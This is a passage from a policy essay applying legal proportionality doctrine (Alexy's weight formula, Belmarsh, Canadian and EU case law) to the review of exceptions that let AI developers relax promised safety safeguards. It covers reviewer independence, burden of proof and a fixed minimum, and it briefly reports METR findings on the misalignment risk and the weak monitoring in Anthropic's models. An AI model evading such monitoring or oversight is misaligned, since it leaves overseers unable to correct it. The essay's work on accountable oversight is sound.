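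With equal abstract weights, the two scales allow 81 combinations of ratings. In 54 of them, one side is stronger on stakes or evidence and at least equal on the other, so it wins whatever numbers the reviewer assigns to the ratings. In 9, the sides are equal on both. In the remaining 18, one side has more at stake and the other has better evidence, so the outcome can depend on those numbers. Disputed requests will probably fall into this last group more often than its size suggests, because a developer with a weak case on both counts has less reason to apply.

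Alexy warns against taking the numbers literally. He thinks nobody can measure interference on a continuous scale, and he uses the arithmetic to illustrate how the judgements fit together. A reviewer who accepts this should publish the six ratings with reasons, try more than one set of numbers, and treat the result as settled only if it is the same for each set.

The reviewer also needs a rule for ties. In the *Titanic* case, the interferences on both sides were serious, and the award of damages for the second insult stood. Alexy says that balancing doesn't determine the result in a tie and leaves the decision-maker some discretion. For safety exceptions, the reviewer should refuse on a tie, because the developer has already promised the safeguard and a reason that is only as strong as the reason for the promise doesn't justify breaking it.

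### Whether the ratings have any rational standard

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued in *Between Facts and Norms* that judges have no rational standards for weighing, so they weigh "either arbitrarily or unreflectively, according to customary standards and hierarchies". Alexy quotes both this passage and the constitutional lawyer Bernhard Schlink, who thought balancing comes down to "subjective and decisionistic evaluations".

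Alexy replies by comparing weighing with the ordinary application of a rule. Suppose the law punishes murder with life imprisonment and counts treacherous killing as murder. A judge can deduce the sentence for someone who killed a sleeping man, but only after deciding that killing a sleeper is treacherous. The judge can't deduce that premise from the rules and has to argue for it, yet few people conclude that applying rules is irrational. The weight formula has the same role as the deduction, because it identifies the judgements that the judge must defend. In the *Titanic* case, the judges defended theirs by explaining what the magazine's other jokes showed about the first insult and why the second was degrading.

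This answers Habermas's claim as he stated it, because the judges gave reasons that other people can examine and reject. In *Balancing, Subsumption, and the Constraining Role of Legal Text*, the American legal philosopher Frederick Schauer accepts Alexy's defence against Habermas but objects that "rationality is not the same as external constraint". He argues that Alexy passes too quickly over the differences between weighing principles and interpreting an authoritative text, even though both can be rational.

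For safety exceptions, Schauer's point matters more than Habermas's. A developer's safety group could write a careful and sincere explanation of why ten weeks without a biology filter is a moderate loss, or an equally careful one of why the loss is serious. Because the company's revenue would depend on which one the group chose, the public needs something that limits the choice.

Worked examples, written before any request arrives, would help. A developer could publish them with its commitment:

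- **Light:** loosening a filter that blocks questions whose answers are in undergraduate textbooks.
- **Moderate:** switching the filter off for laboratories whose staff and research the developer has checked.
- **Serious:** letting anyone use a model above the biology threshold without the filter.

The reviewer would then rate a new request by comparing it with these examples and with earlier decisions, much as the German judges follow precedent. This wouldn't remove disagreement, but a developer that wanted to call open release a moderate loss would have to explain why its own example was wrong.

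### Whether weighing turns rights into quantities

Stavros Tsakyrakis, a Greek constitutional lawyer, objects to the language of weight itself. In *Proportionality: An Assault on Human Rights?* (2009), he argues that balancing treats rights and interests as quantities, which makes a moral decision look like a neutral measurement and lets judges avoid the moral argument. He also argues that balancing includes interests that should not count at all. He criticises the European Court of Human Rights for upholding Austria's seizure of a satirical film after weighing free expression against the religious feelings of people who did not have to watch it.

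Matthias Klatt and Moritz Meister replied to him in *Proportionality – a Benefit to Human Rights?* (2012). They argue that balancing depends on moral argument and makes it visible, because a judge needs a moral argument to rate an interference as serious. They rely here on Alexy's distinction between the structure of an argument and the reasons for its premises. Kai Möller, who defends proportionality on other grounds, makes a similar point in *"Balancing as reasoning" and the problems of legally unaided adjudication*, where he says that striking a "balance" between privacy and security means developing a moral argument about how much of each to protect.

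Klatt and Meister are right about what the method requires, but Tsakyrakis better understands how people are likely to use it. A committee that must decide on a release by Friday may well treat "*W* = 0.5" on a slide as a finding. *Alexy's Theory of Proportionality* warns that users could choose the digits that produce the result they want while ignoring relevant arguments, and concludes that lawyers should abandon the formula and refine the law of balancing instead. This danger is real, because the outcome of 18 combinations depends on the numbers used. A reviewer can avoid most of it by publishing only the ratings and the reasons for them, without *W*.

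Tsakyrakis's complaint about the film has a different remedy, which is to exclude some interests before the weighing starts. The European judges weighed religious feelings because they had accepted them as a legitimate aim. If a reviewer of exceptions refuses at the first stage to count a developer's revenue, nobody will have to weigh it later. Tsakyrakis's criticism applies to a reviewer who admits every interest and relies on balancing to sort them out.

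### Comparing things that have no common measure

Two things are incommensurable if no single unit measures both. In 1988 Justice Antonin Scalia of the US Supreme Court compared balancing to judging whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy. Timothy Endicott's *Proportionality and Incommensurability* (2014) takes the difficulty seriously but does not conclude that judges should stop balancing. Ríos Carrillo's *Proportionality, Comparability, and Parity* (2024) cites Endicott for the view that people should tolerate the method's structural faults because they lack a better alternative.

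Francisco Urbina goes further in *A Critique of Proportionality and Balancing* (2017), where he divides defenders of proportionality into two groups. The first, which includes Alexy, treats proportionality as a way to get the most out of the values at stake. Urbina objects that "the most" has no meaning when the values share no unit. The second treats it as an invitation to what Mathews (2017), in *Book Review*, calls "open-ended moral reasoning, unconstrained by legal sources". This requires no common unit, but it leaves the judge without help from the law. Defenders who, like Möller, avoid the first objection by giving up maximization therefore face the second. Ríos Carrillo takes Urbina's position to imply that judges in hard cases can do no better than rely on the virtue of the legislature.

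Alexy answers that judges compare how much an insult and 12,000 marks each matter from the point of view of the constitution, rather than comparing the two directly. People disagree about what the constitution requires, but they are disagreeing about the same thing. Anyone who thinks a shared point of view is impossible must also think that rational argument about the constitution is impossible. Alexy argues that this point of view and a rough scale are enough to make the two sides commensurable.

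This reply is only partly convincing. Judges who share a point of view are answering the same question, but it may still have no single answer. The reply is also much weaker for safety commitments, because they don't rest on a constitution. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm, so a reviewer can ask how much two courses of action matter for preventing it. The framework has no comparable standard for the value of a biologist's access or a company's growth. Reviewers therefore have Alexy's shared point of view for exceptions that aim to reduce severe harm, but not for most others.

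Virgílio Afonso da Silva gives a better answer in *Comparing the Incommensurable* (2011). He distinguishes incommensurability from incomparability, since two options can lack a common unit and still be ranked. Judges need only choose between concrete options in a particular case, not rank liberty and security in the abstract. The philosopher Ruth Chang, whose work this debate draws on, points out that Mozart was clearly more creative than a talentless painter, even though no unit of creativity covers both music and painting. A reviewer can likewise conclude that sparing a few biologists a day's wait does not justify giving everyone unfiltered help with a pathogen.

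Mozart and Michelangelo are harder to compare. Most people would not call either more creative, but they would also hesitate to call them exactly equal. If the two were equal, a slightly more creative Mozart would clearly beat Michelangelo, and he does not. Chang concludes that they are related in a fourth way, besides better, worse and equal, which she calls parity. Ríos Carrillo applies this to constitutional rights. He argues that judges can compare principles even in the hardest cases, which the sceptics deny, but not by trading degrees of satisfaction, as Alexy proposes, because such trades allow only for more, less or the same.

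Da Silva's answer works when one side clearly matters more, as it will in many requests. In close cases, parity describes the reviewer's difficulty accurately but does not determine which side should prevail. It does suggest a useful check. A reviewer who cannot decide between keeping the other 40 biologists and keeping the safeguard for ten weeks can ask whether keeping 45 would settle the matter. If it would, the two sides were roughly equal and a more accurate count could decide the case. If the reviewer would still be unsure at 45 or 50, counting more carefully will not help. The reviewer then needs a rule for undecided cases and can use the one for ties, under which the developer keeps its promise.

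*On Apples and Oranges*, a comment on an article by the German lawyer Niels Petersen, distinguishes radical scepticism about balancing, radical optimism, and a moderate thesis. The exchanges support a moderate view, in which balancing can rationally settle cases where one side clearly outweighs the other and expose weak reasons in other cases. But a reviewer will sometimes consider everything relevant and still have no answer.

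### When both sides concern the same harm

The incommensurability objection largely disappears if an exception would both raise and lower the chance of the same severe harm. The developer that wants to give software maintainers early access to its model is again an example. It estimates that attackers would get hold of some accounts, raising the chance of a severe cyberattack over the next year by 0.2 percentage points, but that the maintainers' fixes would lower it by 0.5 points. By these estimates, the exception would reduce the risk by 0.3 points.

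The weight formula is worse than subtraction here because a reviewer might rate both changes as moderate and declare a tie, even though one is more than twice as large as the other. The rough grades are useful when no finer measurement exists.

The probabilities are still uncertain. Suppose outside specialists think the increase could be anywhere from 0.05 to 1 point and the reduction anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8. The exception might then lower the risk by 0.75 points or raise it by 0.9, so the reviewer doesn't know which side is larger even though both are in the same unit. The specialists cannot look up how often such attacks happen with help from AI, because there is no long record of them.

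The reviewer can ask how wrong the developer's prediction would have to be before the exception stopped reducing the risk. On the developer's own figures, the exception reduces the risk as long as the maintainers achieve more than 40% of the predicted reduction (0.2 divided by 0.5). Whether they will is easier to investigate than the chance of a severe attack, because the reviewer can check how many of the flaws reported in earlier programmes the maintainers fixed, and how quickly. If they usually fixed fewer than 40% of the important ones, the developer's case is doubtful even if its other figures are right. Alexy's second law supports putting the burden of proof on the developer, since it would be interfering with the public's protection based on its own prediction.

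The reviewer should also check that the harm is the same. OpenAI's definition of severe harm covers both mass casualties and economic damage, so an exception that made an economic disaster less likely and a deadly epidemic more likely could appear to leave the chance of "severe harm" unchanged. The common unit would then hide the hardest part of the comparison, as it would if the exception moved the risk from one group of people to another.

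A developer that wants to stay at the frontier to make rivals safer also claims to reduce the same harm. The comparison is possible in principle, but the developer's evidence is usually much weaker than that of maintainers, who can show which flaws they have fixed. The developer can rarely show that its influence made a rival's model less dangerous.

### When the gain is access or money

If the benefit is access for honest users, the reviewer has no common unit for comparing it with the risk, and the incommensurability objection applies in full. The biologists in the ten-week case would get faster or more convenient research, perhaps a few results they would otherwise have missed, and some freedom to choose their tools. The exception would also slightly raise the chance that thousands of people die.

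This case is still fairly easy. The biologists could use the rival's model in the meantime, so their loss is light or at most moderate, while the loss of protection fits the developer's own description of a serious loss. The comparison resembles the one between Mozart and the talentless painter. The case would be hard if the rival's model were useless for legitimate research, the exception would help tens of thousands of scientists, and good tests indicated that the added risk was very low. Two careful reviewers could then reach different decisions without either making a mistake that the other could point out.

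Some benefits of access can be measured in the same unit as the harms. If researchers need the model to develop a vaccine during an outbreak, the reviewer can compare the lives it might save with the lives it might put at risk. The developer should have to show how the specific work would save lives, because nearly all biology research might save someone eventually.

Money seems easier to handle, since governments already put a price on small risks of death. In recent years, the US Department of Transportation has valued preventing one expected death at around $13 million when it assesses safety rules. In the earlier example, the exception added 5 expected deaths a year, or about one every ten weeks. At that price, ten weeks without the safeguard would cost the public about $12.5 million. A leading developer can earn far more than that in ten weeks, so the exception would pass easily if the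 developer's revenue counted as a benefit.

Using a common unit gives a definite answer, but only by assuming answers to the questions in dispute. The official figure comes largely from studies of what people accept or pay for small changes in their own risk, such as higher wages for dangerous work. The possible victims of a released model have not agreed to the risk, and the company would keep the money. The expected figure also treats one certain death and a 1 in 5,000 chance of 5,000 deaths as the same loss, although many people would regard the second as worse. It is more honest to exclude revenue as an aim, as the first stage does, and to state the judgement about access openly.

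### A minimum that weighing cannot override

Some legal systems set limits that balancing cannot override. The German constitution forbids any law to affect the essence of a basic right, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires every limitation to respect the essence of the right it limits. In *Schrems* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that a law giving public authorities general access to the content of electronic communications compromised the essence of the right to private life. The European Convention's ban on torture has no list of aims that could justify an exception, and it applies even in a war or public emergency.

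Alexy offers a softer version. He thinks that calling a severely disabled man a cripple in public attacks his dignity so seriously that hardly any reason could justify it. As an interference approaches this level, the strength of the reasons needed to justify it rises so fast that the right itself becomes a limit. He describes such limits as firm and clear, though a judge finds them only by balancing.

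His formula shows why this may not be enough for safety exceptions. On the nine-class scale, a loss of the highest class counts as 256, and a gain in the lowest of the three "serious" classes counts as 64. With good evidence on both sides and equal abstract weights, *W* is 4 and the exception fails clearly. If the evidence of the loss is merely "not evidently false", *W* falls to 1 and the exception no longer fails clearly. Evidence this weak is normal for the gravest AI risks. A fixed minimum would not depend on how the reviewer rated the evidence. It would also protect reviewers from pressure, since a developer could not justify an exception by offering a large enough benefit.

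Current policies contain little that resembles a fixed minimum. OpenAI's minimum under section 4.3 falls whenever the rival's safeguards do, and its condition on overall risk could still allow a dangerous level of total risk to the public. Anthropic's plan to maintain its protections against known biological weapons comes closest, although the company could amend it.

One serious argument against a minimum is that it can cause the harm it is meant to prevent. In 2006 the German Federal Constitutional Court struck down a statute that allowed the air force to shoot down a passenger plane that hijackers meant to use as a weapon. The judges held that the state may not treat innocent passengers as mere objects in order to save others, however many people might die on the ground. A minimum for AI safeguards could similarly forbid an exception, such as early access for software maintainers, that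 would have lowered the total risk.

Deciding what the minimum should be is also hard. A numerical cap is more realistic than a ban on adding any risk, which would stop every release. For instance, if a developer promised never to exceed an absolute risk of 0.5% in a year, no benefit could justify relaxing the safeguards on the model in the earlier calculation, because that would raise its risk to 1%. But the developer produces the estimate, and under pressure it could persuade itself that the figure was 0.4%. Applying the cap to the top of the plausible range would help, though for some models the range would be so wide that the cap would forbid their release even with full safeguards.

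A short list of actions would be easier to check, and the best candidates are steps that nobody can reverse. A developer could promise that no exception will let it publish the weights of a model above its biology or cyber threshold without the promised safeguards, or weaken the protection of those weights against theft. Outsiders can see whether a company has published weights, and an auditor can inspect its security. Neither promise would have prevented the software maintainers from getting early access through the developer's servers, so a minimum this narrow would avoid most of the cases where a rigid rule does harm. The reviewer could weigh reversible steps in the usual way.

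A developer might still face a case where breaching even this minimum would lower the total risk. But any developer that believes its own leadership makes the world safer could claim an exception for such cases. The minimum will only hold if it also binds developers who are sincerely convinced that breaching it would help, even though one of them will occasionally be right.

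## Choosing who reviews the exception and how strictly

Two reviewers can take the same request through all four stages and reach opposite results because one trusts the developer's claims more than the other does. In the earlier example, a developer wants to give software maintainers early access to its model. It estimated that this would increase the risk of a severe cyberattack by 0.2 percentage points and reduce it by 0.5, while outside specialists gave ranges of 0.05 to 1 for the increase and 0.1 to 0.8 for the reduction.

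A reviewer who asks only whether the developer's estimates are reasonable will approve the exception, since both fall inside the specialists' ranges. A reviewer who asks whether the exception is more likely than not to reduce the risk will refuse it, since the chance of that is about 42%, assuming that every value in each range is equally likely and the two quantities are independent.

The first reviewer shows more deference, meaning that they give more weight to the decision-maker's own judgement. Critics of proportionality object that a reviewer can defer so much that every measure passes. In the ten-week biology case, such a reviewer would take the developer's word that it wants to keep university biologists, assume that dropping the filter might help, believe the staff who call vetting too slow, and accept the safety group's rating of the danger as moderate. None of these steps is absurd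 on its own, but the developer would end up with an official finding that its exception was proportionate, which could leave the public worse off than if there had been no review.

### Why judges hold back

The European Court of Human Rights gives governments some latitude, which it calls the margin of appreciation. In *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), it reviewed the British authorities' seizure of *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a handbook for schoolchildren with a section on sex. The book circulated freely in much of Europe, but the Court upheld the seizure by 13 votes to 1, partly because it considered national authorities better placed than international judges to know what their own country's morals require.

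The margin of appreciation varies with the right, the aim and how far European states agree. In *S. and Marper v. United Kingdom* (2008), the Court gave Britain much less room to keep the DNA of unconvicted people because most other states did not keep it. It added that a state claiming "a pioneer role in the development of new technologies" has a special responsibility to strike the right balance. A frontier developer makes the same claim, so it would have little basis to object if a reviewer held it to the same responsibility.

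In *Proportionality and Variable Intensity of Review* (2006), the British legal scholar Julian Rivers argues that the more seriously a measure limits a right, the stronger the evidence and reasons a judge should demand. He also separates two grounds for deferring to another body. A judge may think that the body is better at establishing the facts, or that it has the democratic standing to choose between several acceptable policies.

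A developer can rely on the first of these grounds, because its staff know their model better than any outsider will. It can't rely on the second, because the people who bear the risk didn't elect its leaders and can't vote them out. A reviewer may therefore give weight to an engineer's estimate of how often a filter fails, but should give none to the company's opinion that the public should accept those failures.

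### Belmarsh

In a British case, judges deferred on one question but not on the next. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Parliament let the Home Secretary detain foreign nationals indefinitely without trial if he suspected them of international terrorism and could not deport them. Several were held in Belmarsh prison in London. To pass this law, Britain had to suspend part of its duty to respect the right to liberty. The European Convention on Human Rights allows this only in an emergency "threatening the life of the nation", and only as far as the situation strictly requires.

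Nine judges of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided *A v. Secretary of State for the Home Department* in December 2004. Eight accepted that there was an emergency, some with misgivings, and Lord Hoffmann rejected the claim. Lord Bingham gave great weight to the view of ministers and Parliament because the question was political and called for predictions about what terrorists might do.

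Seven judges nevertheless found that the detentions went further than the emergency required. British citizens also posed a serious threat, yet the government dealt with them without locking them up indefinitely and had not shown why the same methods would fail for foreigners. The foreign suspects were free to leave for any country that would take them, which made little sense if they were too dangerous to release. The Attorney General argued that judges should leave such matters to elected institutions. Lord Bingham replied that independent judges who apply the law are also part of a democratic state.

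The judges did not need expertise in terrorism to see that the government was treating similar dangers differently. A reviewer of AI exceptions can make the same kind of comparison. For example, if a developer responded to a rival's unguarded cyber model by vetting its own customers, it should have to explain why it cannot also vet biologists.

The reviewer has less reason to defer on whether the exception has been triggered than the Lords had on whether there was an emergency. A claim that a rival has released a dangerous model without safeguards is mostly a matter of fact, which testers can check, and the developer making the claim profits if people believe it.

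The judges also could not release anyone, and strict review is of limited use to the people affected if the reviewer cannot stop the measure. The judges quashed the order suspending the right and declared the statute incompatible with the Convention, but under British law such a declaration leaves a statute in force. The detention powers lasted until Parliament replaced them with restrictions called control orders in March 2005.

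### What courts strike down, and at which stage

Niels Petersen's *Proportionality and Judicial Activism* (2017) tests the worry that judges use proportionality to take power from legislatures, which is the opposite of the deference objection. Petersen examined the fundamental-rights decisions of the highest courts of Canada, Germany and South Africa. He found that the test gives judges a great deal of discretion, but that institutional constraints kept all three courts from using it for activism. This finding is less reassuring about AI than about courts, because a reviewer whose contract the developer can end has far more reason to be restrained than a constitutional court, which has secure judges and a public that expects governments to obey it.

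Courts also differ in the stage at which measures fail. Dieter Grimm, a former judge of the German Federal Constitutional Court, compared his court with Canada's in *Proportionality in Canadian and German Constitutional Jurisprudence* (2007). Canadian judges settle most cases at the necessity stage, while German judges leave the hard question for balancing. In both countries, only a few extreme measures fail the suitability test. *R. v. Oakes 1986–1997* (Trakman, Cole-Hamilton and Gatien, 1998) reviewed the Canadian decisions from those years and likewise found that governments usually lost at the necessity stage.

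For years, Canadian courts decided almost no cases at the last stage, balancing. The constitutional scholar Peter Hogg argued that it was redundant, because a law that had passed the other stages would always pass this one. Chief Justice McLachlin answered him in the Hutterian Brethren case, pointing out that the earlier stages all start from the law's purpose and only the last takes full account of the harm. The Supreme Court later held in *R. v. K.R.J.* (2016) that Parliament could not apply a new ban on contact with children to people who had offended before the ban existed, because the measure failed balancing even though it passed every other stage.

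Overall failure rates vary enormously:

- Morton, Russell and Withey (1992), in *The Supreme Court's First One Hundred Charter of Rights Decisions*, found that people claiming a right won about a third of the time. Many of these cases concerned police conduct rather than legislation.
- The European Court of Human Rights, despite its margin of appreciation, has found at least one violation in more than 80% of its judgments.
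- Public Citizen, an American consumer group critical of the World Trade Organization, counted 44 attempts by governments to defend a measure under the WTO's general exceptions. In *Only One of 44 Attempts* (2015), it reported that a single one had succeeded, a French ban on asbestos.

None of these figures measures strictness directly, because the courts did not hear comparable cases. The European Court rejects the great majority of applications before judgment, so the ones that remain are unusually strong. Countries seldom bring a WTO complaint they expect to lose. Still, the WTO record is hard to reconcile with the claim that every measure passes. The government relying on the exception has to prove most of its case in WTO disputes.

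OpenAI and Anthropic, whose policies have no necessity test, have therefore left out the stage at which Canadian governments have most often lost.

### Who decides inside the companies

At both companies, the people who decide whether to go ahead are also responsible for the company's commercial success.

| Who | What they see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards | Recommend |
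| OpenAI's chief executive or a designee | The group's recommendation and reasons | Decide, and accept any remaining risk |
| OpenAI's board and its Safety and Security Committee | Whatever reports they request | Review decisions; the board may reverse them |
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The full Risk Report and staff criticism of it | Decide, unless marginal risk plays a major role |
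| Anthropic's Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | The same report and criticism | Approve or refuse if marginal risk plays a major role |

The Safety Advisory Group is the body at OpenAI best equipped to examine an exception, and it can ask outside experts for an opinion, but it is also the least independent. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and decides whose terms to renew, so a member who often objects could lose their place. Leadership can also act without the group's participation, since the framework does not allow the group to "filibuster".

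Anthropic's policy gives one official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, several jobs that can conflict. The officer approves deployments, decides what the policy means and receives reports that the company has broken it. The policy partly addresses this by letting staff report violations to another executive and by requiring that a Board member hear any complaint about the officer's own conduct. At least 200 employees also see the unredacted Risk Report, which makes a weak justification harder to hide, though none of them can stop a release.

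OpenAI's board can reverse a decision, while Anthropic's Board and Trust must approve certain decisions in advance. If the directors are busy or badly informed, an exception therefore goes ahead at OpenAI but waits at Anthropic. Approval in advance is the better rule for exceptions, because a reversal comes too late once somebody has misused the model. However, executives should not decide when that approval is required.

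Neither a board of directors nor a board of trustees is a good reviewer on its own. Directors get most of their information from management and have a duty to protect the company's finances. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company, so they are better placed to refuse an exception, but they would need technical help to check what executives told them.

### What METR's reviews show about outsiders

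METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments several times, and these reviews are the best test so far of what an outside reviewer can do. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) examined the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

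Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Without access to the private report, they would have been too generous. Their reasoning also helps in deciding how long an exception should last. A finding of low risk that rests on what a model cannot do no longer holds once a more capable model arrives, so a reviewer who approves an exception on that ground should make it end then.

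The terms of the review were weak. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described the result as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but reviewers who know a company has a veto may write more cautiously even if the company never uses it.

Anthropic has since given METR better terms. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a METR team would get access much like an employee's. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) says that the team has six researchers, who get company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can no longer veto publication and can demand redactions only in narrow categories, such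 as customer data, legal advice and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

How much this helps readers is less certain. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, so readers know the evidence exists but have to trust METR's reading of it.

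In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. He also rejects Anthropic's comparison of METR to the supervisors that governments place inside banks, because Anthropic can revoke METR's authority.

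Two findings that METR published about Anthropic are some evidence against capture, because a captured reviewer would probably not have published either. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. In November, METR agreed that the risk had been low but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

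But Gyges is right that METR lacked authority, since it could criticise Anthropic's reasoning but could not block anything. Even Anthropic's formal policy requires a full external review only when a significantly redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model or when the Trust asks for one. The reviewers have 30 days to comment and receive the report up to a week after the Board and Trust do, so the directors could approve a decision before reading the criticism of it. Anthropic says it will try to have the external review finished first and may later require this, but it should do so for exceptions now.

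### Auditors under the White House accord

Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026. Officials met with them on December 3 to set deadlines. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company promised to set up its own safety team and appoint an outside auditor by December 31. By January 31, 2027, each is also to have minimum internal standards for its controls in place and will "aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance.

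These terms would give every signatory some outside scrutiny, which is more than most have promised individually, but they do little to specify its quality. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A company could therefore meet the first deadline by signing a contract with an auditor.

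The controls also cover a narrow subject. The White House described them as monitoring the alignment of models so that the models do not get into digital or technical systems "in unexpected ways". That responds to incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face. An auditor who checked only these controls could find them all working while the company switched off its biology filter because of a rival. The companies could avoid this by including the review of exceptions in the auditors' contracts, with a right to see every request and to publish a conclusion.

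Government reviewers would not necessarily be more independent. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. A government that wants its national companies to win an AI race also has its own reasons to approve an exception.

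### The case for deference

A reviewer can also be too strict. If the software maintainers would fix more flaws than attackers could exploit, refusing them early access makes a severe attack more likely, and nobody will trace such an attack back to the refusal. Developers can give reviewers better reasons to defer to them than their own convenience.

A developer's staff understand the evidence best. They know which tests were easy for a model for uninteresting reasons and which safeguard fails when traffic is heavy. Outsiders may struggle to interpret the evidence even with full access. After its November assessment, METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. But shared uncertainty is a poor reason to decide in the developer's favor. The reviewer can defer to the staff on particular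 measurements, where they can show their work, and still be free to decide what follows when nobody knows what the evidence means.

Some exceptions also need a quick decision. A flaw in widely used software may need fixing within the week, and a 30-day review would then have the same effect as a refusal. OpenAI's framework already lets its advisory group fast-track a report when a risk of severe harm develops rapidly, so quick review is possible. For exceptions, a reviewer could grant provisional approval for up to 14 days, for reversible steps only, if the developer shows that waiting would increase the risk of severe harm. Fear of losing customers would not be sufficient grounds. Publishing a model's weights would be ineligible however urgent the reason, because it can't be reversed.

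Some facts have to stay secret. Anthropic's examples are information that malicious actors could use and commercially sensitive details about computing power and training. Attackers could also learn how to get past a filter from a full account of why it fails. This is a sound reason to keep evidence from the public, but not from the reviewer. Britain has long had a specialist tribunal that can read secret evidence in terrorism cases, and it heard the Belmarsh detainees' case before the Lords did. If a developer withholds evidence even from a reviewer bound to secrecy, the reviewer should assume that the evidence would have hurt the request, as McLachlin did when the Canadian government withheld its tobacco study.

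### A setting for each stage

The developer should carry the burden of proof at every stage because it made the commitment, wants to depart from it, and holds most of the evidence. If the evidence is inconclusive, the safeguard stays. The standard of proof can vary between stages, and the reviewer can defer to the developer on some points while still deciding whether to allow the exception.

| Stage | What the developer must prove | Where the reviewer may defer |
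|---|---|---|
| Trigger | That the rival's conduct more likely than not happened as described, using tests others can repeat | Almost nowhere |
| Legitimate aim | That this was its real reason at the time, and one that may count | Nowhere on what counts |
| Suitability | That relaxing the safeguard would more likely than not advance the aim | On technical predictions with a good record |
| Necessity | That no available alternative serves the aim in a real and substantial way while clearly saving protection | On engineering difficulty, but not on cost without accounts |
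| Balancing | That the gain outweighs the protection lost, with a higher standard for serious losses | On individual estimates, but never on the final rating |

The higher standard at the last stage follows Rivers and the judges in the Pharmacy case. A reviewer could set that standard at 75% for exceptions that weaken protection against severe harm. The figure is somewhat arbitrary, but a published number is harder to loosen under pressure than a standard stated in words.

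The case of the software maintainers shows what difference the stricter standard makes. On the specialists' original ranges, the chance that early access would reduce the risk was 42%, and the request fails. Suppose the developer then produces records showing that maintainers fixed nearly all the important flaws in earlier programmes, and the specialists raise their range for the reduction to between 0.5 and 0.8 points. The chance rises to about 63%. That would satisfy an ordinary standard of "more likely than not", and the developer would have no reason to improve its vetting. But it falls short of 75%, so the developer could improve its vetting so that attackers get hold of fewer accounts. If this brought the top of the range for the added risk down from 1 point to 0.5, the exception would reduce the risk throughout both ranges, and the reviewer should approve it.

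A strict standard needs a reviewer who can apply it without risking their pay or position. The developer should therefore pay the reviewer in advance for a fixed term that it cannot cut short, and let a body like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust approve the choice of reviewer. It should also agree that an exception takes effect only after the reviewer approves it. The developer could still break such a contract when a lot of money is at stake, but it would have to do so openly.

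The public can't judge the reviewer without seeing the decision. Before the exception takes effect, the developer should publish:

- the safeguard it will relax, for which model and users, and until when;
- the trigger and the aim, with the date on which the company first recorded its reason;
- the alternatives the reviewer considered and why each one failed;
- the ratings of loss and gain, with reasons and any dissent;
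- who the reviewer is, who pays, and what access the reviewer had;
- the kind of information left out, and whether the reviewer agrees that it had to be.

In a provisional case, the developer could publish the first two items immediately and the others within the 14 days. In every case, it should leave out details that would help an attacker.

The reviewer should also publish refusals and withdrawn requests, at least in summary, and state the stage at which each one failed. If outsiders see only approvals, they can't tell a strict reviewer who received good requests from a lenient one who approved everything.

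## Reviewing exceptions made by regulators

When a safety commitment has legal force, the developer no longer makes the final decision on exceptions. A public body may grant an exception openly, or tolerate one by doing nothing when it learns that a company has departed from its commitment. In Europe, that body must satisfy a proportionality test, but lawyers designed the test to protect companies from regulators.

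### A test that protects the company

Under Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union, EU action "shall not exceed what is necessary to achieve the objectives of the Treaties". A company can use this limit to challenge an excessive demand, but nobody can use it to complain that the EU demanded too little.

In *Science* in February 2026, Mougán and colleagues explained how the proportionality principle applies to the tests that regulators require of AI developers. A required test must achieve a minimum level of effectiveness for a legitimate aim, there must be no equally effective but less restrictive alternative, and the burden must not "clearly outweigh" the benefit. For example, if a regulator demanded a three-month laboratory trial when a two-week one would provide the same information, the developer could object that the longer trial was unnecessary. Regulators have some discretion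 when the assessment is complex and a court would be no better placed to make it in hindsight.

They also explain that a measure is suitable only if the regulator implements it "consistently and systematically". A regulator that excuses one developer from a test therefore gives the next developer an argument that the test itself is no longer lawful. Regulators have good reason to grant few exceptions and to explain how each differs from the requests they refuse.

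The EU's lawmakers mostly used proportionality in the same protective sense when they amended the AI Act in July 2026. In the recitals (introductory reasons) of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they gave proportionality as a reason to extend support for small companies to slightly larger ones and to simplify the registration of some AI systems. They also defended a new ban on systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent as a justified limit on free expression and the freedom to conduct a business, closely tailored to its aims. Here the test protects the companies' freedoms, and the victims' rights are the reason for limiting them.

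### Relief under the EU's code of practice

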